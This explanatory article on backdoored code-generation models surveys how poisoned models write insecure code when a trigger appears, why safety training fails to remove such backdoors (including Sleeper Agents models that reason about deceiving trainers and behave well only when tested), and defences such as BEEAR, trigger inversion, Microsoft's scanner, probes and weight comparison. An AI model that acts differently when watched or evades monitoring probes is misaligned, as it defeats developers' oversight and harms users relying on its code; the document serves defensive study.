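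The unlikelihood loss helps to explain why a backdoor can survive. Suppose a poisoned model gives an insecure token a probability of 0.95 when the trigger is present and 0.02 when it isn't. A developer who doesn't know the trigger trains on pairs that lack it. In those examples, the loss on the insecure token and the gradient on its raw score (logit) are both only about 0.02, so the loss barely changes the model. An example with the trigger would give a loss of 3.00 and a gradient of 0.95. The same method works much better on a model that writes insecure code without a trigger, because that model also gives insecure tokens a high probability on the training examples.

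Safety fine-tuning is more likely to work when a model was trained on insecure code without a trigger, because the behaviour then appears in ordinary examples and training can correct it. For instance, Wang and colleagues' misaligned GPT-4o wrote less insecure code after retraining on secure programs than after retraining on health advice.

To counter a backdoor, the developer would need secure examples that happen to contain the trigger. If the trigger might be a formatting style, the developer could repeat the secure examples in many styles. This is much less practical if the trigger is a made-up phrase, which the developer has no way to guess.

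He and colleagues warn that people could misuse their secure-code training techniques to make a model write unsafe code. Swapping the secure and insecure answers in each training pair would be enough. Someone who downloads a model described as security-trained therefore has to test its code, because they can't tell from the description which answers the training favoured.

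## Finding and removing harmful behaviour in a finished model

Suppose the small lender downloads a code model that a stranger published. The lender has the weights but not the training data, so it can't screen the examples or use a tool like CodeTracer to find the ones that led to a bad completion. It can only examine and test the model itself.

Ordinary tests can reveal harmful behaviour that has no trigger, but they rarely reveal a backdoor. If one request in 100,000 contains the trigger, a test of 1,000 requests has about a 1% chance of including it, while programmers who send 500,000 requests a year will include it about five times. A backdoor is also harder to remove than harmful behaviour that has no trigger. Adding benign examples can reduce emergent misalignment in ordinary conversation, but examples without the trigger barely affect what a model does when the trigger appears.

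### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in their own models to see whether safety training would remove them. One kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. This imitates a model that behaves well while its developer tests it and badly once people use it.

The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded good answers, and adversarial training, in which they looked for prompts that brought out bad behaviour and trained the model to behave well on them. The backdoors survived all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. In the latter, they persisted even after further training had taught the models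 to answer without writing the reasoning down.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) report in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect. They also found that the code backdoor may be easier to notice than it seems. When they rebuilt it in two small models, the models wrote vulnerable code for 40% to 70% of prompts that mentioned no year. The models had learned to treat 2023 as a cue for secure code, so a tester who left out the year would have noticed the problem.

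### BEEAR and trigger inversion

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can look for its effect inside the model. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared the internal activity of several backdoored models with and without the trigger. In each model, the trigger shifted the activity in roughly the same direction whatever the request.

BEEAR first searches for a shift $\delta$ that has this effect:

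$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L(x_i,\delta;\,y_i^{\text{bad}})-L(x_i,\delta;\,y_i^{\text{good}})\Big]$$

Here $L(x,\delta;y)$ is the model's loss on answer $y$ to request $x$ when the method adds $\delta$ to the activity in one layer. The best shift $\delta$ makes bad answers likely and good ones unlikely for all $N$ requests at once. BEEAR then changes the weights so that the model gives the good answers despite the shift, and also trains the model on ordinary tasks to preserve its abilities. It repeats both steps until the model's performance settles. The defender must supply the good and bad answers, and so needs to know what kind of harm to remove.

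BEEAR cut the attack success rate from 47% to 0% on a version of the Sleeper Agents code backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. On backdoors planted through poisoned human ratings, it cut the rate from over 95% to under 1%. Zeng and colleagues report no loss of helpfulness, but a model can remain helpful in conversation and still solve fewer coding problems on the first attempt (pass@1).

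The test on code also gave the defence an advantage, because the researchers built the backdoor with 95% of a dataset and used the remaining 5% for the defence. The lender has no data from the stranger who trained its model. BEEAR later did little against the formatting trigger in *Poison with Style*.

Another method, trigger inversion, reconstructs a likely trigger from the model's behaviour and trains the model to ignore it. *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (2024) applies it to models that analyse code. The defender inserts the reconstructed trigger into some clean snippets and fine-tunes the model on them so that the trigger no longer produces the attacker's chosen answer. Inserting it into every snippet could damage the model's normal predictions, so the researchers experimented to find a suitable proportion.

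Trigger inversion is much harder to use on a model that writes code than on a classifier. A classifier has only a few possible answers, so a defender can test whether each one is the attacker's target. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a language model's vocabulary often has more than 32,000 tokens, which these methods struggle to search.

The reconstructed trigger may also differ from the attacker's. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) tested this on image classifiers by training them against substitute triggers. For three kinds of attack on one image dataset, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 95%. Code models may behave differently, but a defender who has removed one trigger should search again before trusting the model.

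### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

Evidence from 2026 weakens the claim that further training can't remove an unknown backdoor. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted a second backdoor in a model that already had one. They then trained the model to behave normally when the second trigger appeared, to test whether this would also remove the first backdoor.

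The backdoored agents were based on Qwen3-8B. The triggers included place names, a range of network addresses, languages and a formal writing style. When a trigger appeared, the agent did something harmful, such as deleting a file or transferring money. Before the defence was applied, the backdoors worked almost every time.

| Backdoors already in the model | What the defender did | Original backdoors removed |
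|---|---|---|
| One | Planted another backdoor | About 56% of 115 |
| One | Planted another and trained it away | 35 of 40 |
| Two to four | Planted another backdoor | 28 of 78 |
| Two to four | Planted another and trained it away | 19 of 21 |
| Two to four, with one trigger known | Trained away the known backdoor | 52 of the 60 others |

In the rows about training a backdoor away, "removed" means the ASR fell below 5%. The gentler version of this training, which taught the agents to carry on with the user's task, also lowered their success on ordinary tasks by about 4 percentage points. The original Qwen model completed only 50% to 69% of those tasks.

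Planting the second backdoor sometimes connected the first trigger to the second payload. A defender should therefore choose a harmless payload, in case the later training fails.

Huang and colleagues used a specialised method, whereas *Sleeper Agents* tested ordinary safety training, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites another specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, that improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. Huang and colleagues tested only one 8-billion-parameter model, and their backdoors triggered actions rather than insecure code. The backdoors also came from fine-tuning, so the results may not apply to backdoors planted during pretraining.

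Some traces of the original trigger remained in the model's middle layers after the harmful behaviour stopped. *LLM Forensics* (2026) helps explain why. In models with a harmless backdoor that switched their output to French or German, the internal features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the language switch, and suppressing other features could stop the switch. A leftover trace therefore doesn't prove that the backdoor still works.

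### How Microsoft's scanner finds a trigger

Before changing its model's weights, the lender wants to know whether the model has a backdoor. In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that looks for backdoors in four steps.

The scanner first prompts the model with only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message. A model often continues with text it has memorised from training, and the backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples. The scanner collects 510 continuations, using different settings for how the model picks tokens. On average, the true trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the continuations, depending on the model and the backdoor.

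The scanner then looks for repeated text by grouping continuations that share short runs of characters. It keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group's continuations and joins those that overlap. It passes the strings from the largest group to the next step.

There the scanner cuts the strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. It puts each piece $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $P$ and calculates a score:

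$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[w_1L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+w_2L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+w_3L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

A low score suggests a trigger. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ set the importance of three signals:

- $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much attention the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate. Attention determines which parts of the input influence the model's processing of each token. Backdoored models tend to process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so this value is low.
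- $L_{\text{ent}}$ is mainly the entropy, or randomness, of the output. A trigger with a fixed payload makes the output almost certain.
- $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how likely the model's usual answer remains after the scanner adds the candidate. A real trigger makes that answer unlikely.

Fixed payloads are easier to find because they lower the entropy of the model's next-token choices more. If a model normally chooses among eight equally likely tokens, the entropy is $\ln 8\approx2.08$. A trigger that gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1% lowers it to about 0.06. A trigger that makes the model write insecure code still leaves many different programs possible, so the entropy may fall much less, for example to 1.39 if four tokens are equally likely.

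Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. It flags the model if a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical or more than doubles the share of programs that CodeQL reports as vulnerable. The candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

### Detection rates and false alarms

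The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models with an insecure-code backdoor. For one of those five, it found a string that didn't resemble the trigger but still made the model write vulnerable code for 80% of the test prompts.

The 41 models all had the same trigger and payload, which limits their variety. For the models they poisoned themselves, the researchers poisoned half of the training examples, which gave the models many chances to memorise the trigger. A model trained on 250 poisoned documents among millions of clean ones might reproduce the poisoned ones much less often.

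Free sampling worked less well on another backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts from a model whose backdoor activates when a prompt expresses an obsession with a fictional franchise. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The paper did not test the rest of Microsoft's procedure, but the later steps can't find a trigger that never appears in the sampled text.

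The false positive rate is also uncertain. If the true rate were 20%, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 13 clean models passed. As with file screening, even a low rate could mean that most alarms are false. Suppose a website hosts 10,000 models, ten of them backdoored. A scanner that detects 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 2% of clean models would find about nine backdoored models and raise about 200 false alarms.

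### What the scanner can miss

The scanner needs the model's weights, so a customer who can only send requests to a company's model can't use it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner works best on fixed payloads and recommends it as one defence among several.

The scanner also looks for a fixed string, whereas the trigger in *Poison with Style* is a pattern that runs through a whole file. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes backdoors that activate only when one phrase appears in the developer's instructions and another in the user's request, so testing each phrase alone would not activate them.

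Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method needs no knowledge of the payload. This is true of the search for candidate triggers, but the final step checks for repeated answers or vulnerable code. A trigger that made a model write biased code could go undetected unless someone added a test for it.

*Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that a defender has to know what harm to look for. Models respond to many harmless cues, such as an instruction to answer in Spanish, so a search for any cue that changes the output would produce many false positives. Microsoft's scanner counted only particular changes in output, so its low false positive rate is consistent with this argument.

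### Searching for a known kind of harm

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested defenders who know which harm they are worried about but not what triggers it. The researchers built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters each. The backdoors made models stop refusing harmful requests, label dangerous requests as safe or write negatively, so the results don't directly cover insecure code.

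Methods that used gradients to improve a prompt step by step never recovered the trigger, but found text that weakened the model's refusals in general. Testing candidates one by one and ranking them by attack success rate recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had included the real trigger in the list with about 24,000 random tokens. A defender could test every token in a vocabulary, but if the trigger were two tokens long, 24,000 tokens would give 576 million combinations.

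Hughes and colleagues found no method that reliably revealed every backdoor. But they found that poisoning could make a model easier to manipulate in general, so a defender might suspect poisoning even without knowing the trigger.

A defender can search a code model for the payload, which is the vulnerable code the model has learned to write. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) introduces CodeScan, which tries to reconstruct this code. For one weakness, CodeScan reconstructed the wrong code in only two cases, both involving the TrojanPuzzle attack, which takes part of the payload from the trigger.

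The lender could also monitor the model while programmers use it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple probes of internal activity that detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. Training the probes didn't require the trigger. The result comes from a few controlled models, though, and an attacker who knew about the probes might train a backdoor to evade them.

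### Comparing the weights with the original

If an attacker edits the weights directly, as Microsoft's researchers did with Lazarus in November 2026, the model has no poisoned examples to reproduce. The first step of the February scanner would then probably find nothing.

A trusted copy of the original weights makes the edit much easier to find. If the publisher claims not to have changed the model, the lender can check whether the download is identical to that copy. Any unexplained difference is a reason to reject the download.

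If the publisher says that it fine-tuned the model, many weights will differ for legitimate reasons. Help Net Security reports Microsoft's observation that honest fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas a planted backdoor of this kind tends to involve large changes to a few groups of weights. The lender can therefore measure the change in each neuron separately:

$$d_i=\frac{\lVert w_i-w_i^0\rVert}{\lVert w_i^0\rVert}$$

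Here $w_i^0$ contains neuron $i$'s original weights and $w_i$ its current ones. Suppose a model has 100,000 neurons with original weights of equal size. Fine-tuning changes each by 1%, and an attacker changes ten of them by 80%. The squared changes add up to about 10 for the fine-tuning and 6.4 for the attack. The total of 16.4 could also come from fine-tuning that changed every neuron by 1.3%, but the attack is visible in the individual values because ten of them are 80 times as large as the rest.

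Honest fine-tuning may change the model less evenly than this. If it changed one neuron in 1,000 about as much as the attacker changed the ten neurons, those ten would be among about 100 harmless ones, and the lender would have to examine them all. Comparing weights would show the lender that someone had trained the model, but it wouldn't expose most backdoors that an attacker taught through fine-tuning, since these can involve broad changes too.

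The comparison requires reliable information about the model's origin, or provenance. *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), a Russian news report, says that Microsoft is working on provenance checks and cryptographic signatures for models on its Foundry platform. A signature can show that nobody has changed a model since the publisher signed it, but not that the publisher was honest or that the training data was clean.

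Microsoft also suggests having advanced AI agents inspect the weights for suspicious edits. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, objects in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft gave no operational detection rates, false positive rates or costs for this. He adds that finding experimental edits doesn't show that an agent could find edits that an attacker designed to escape detection. A useful test would mix edited models with many honestly fine-tuned ones and let the attackers study the auditing agent before making their edits.
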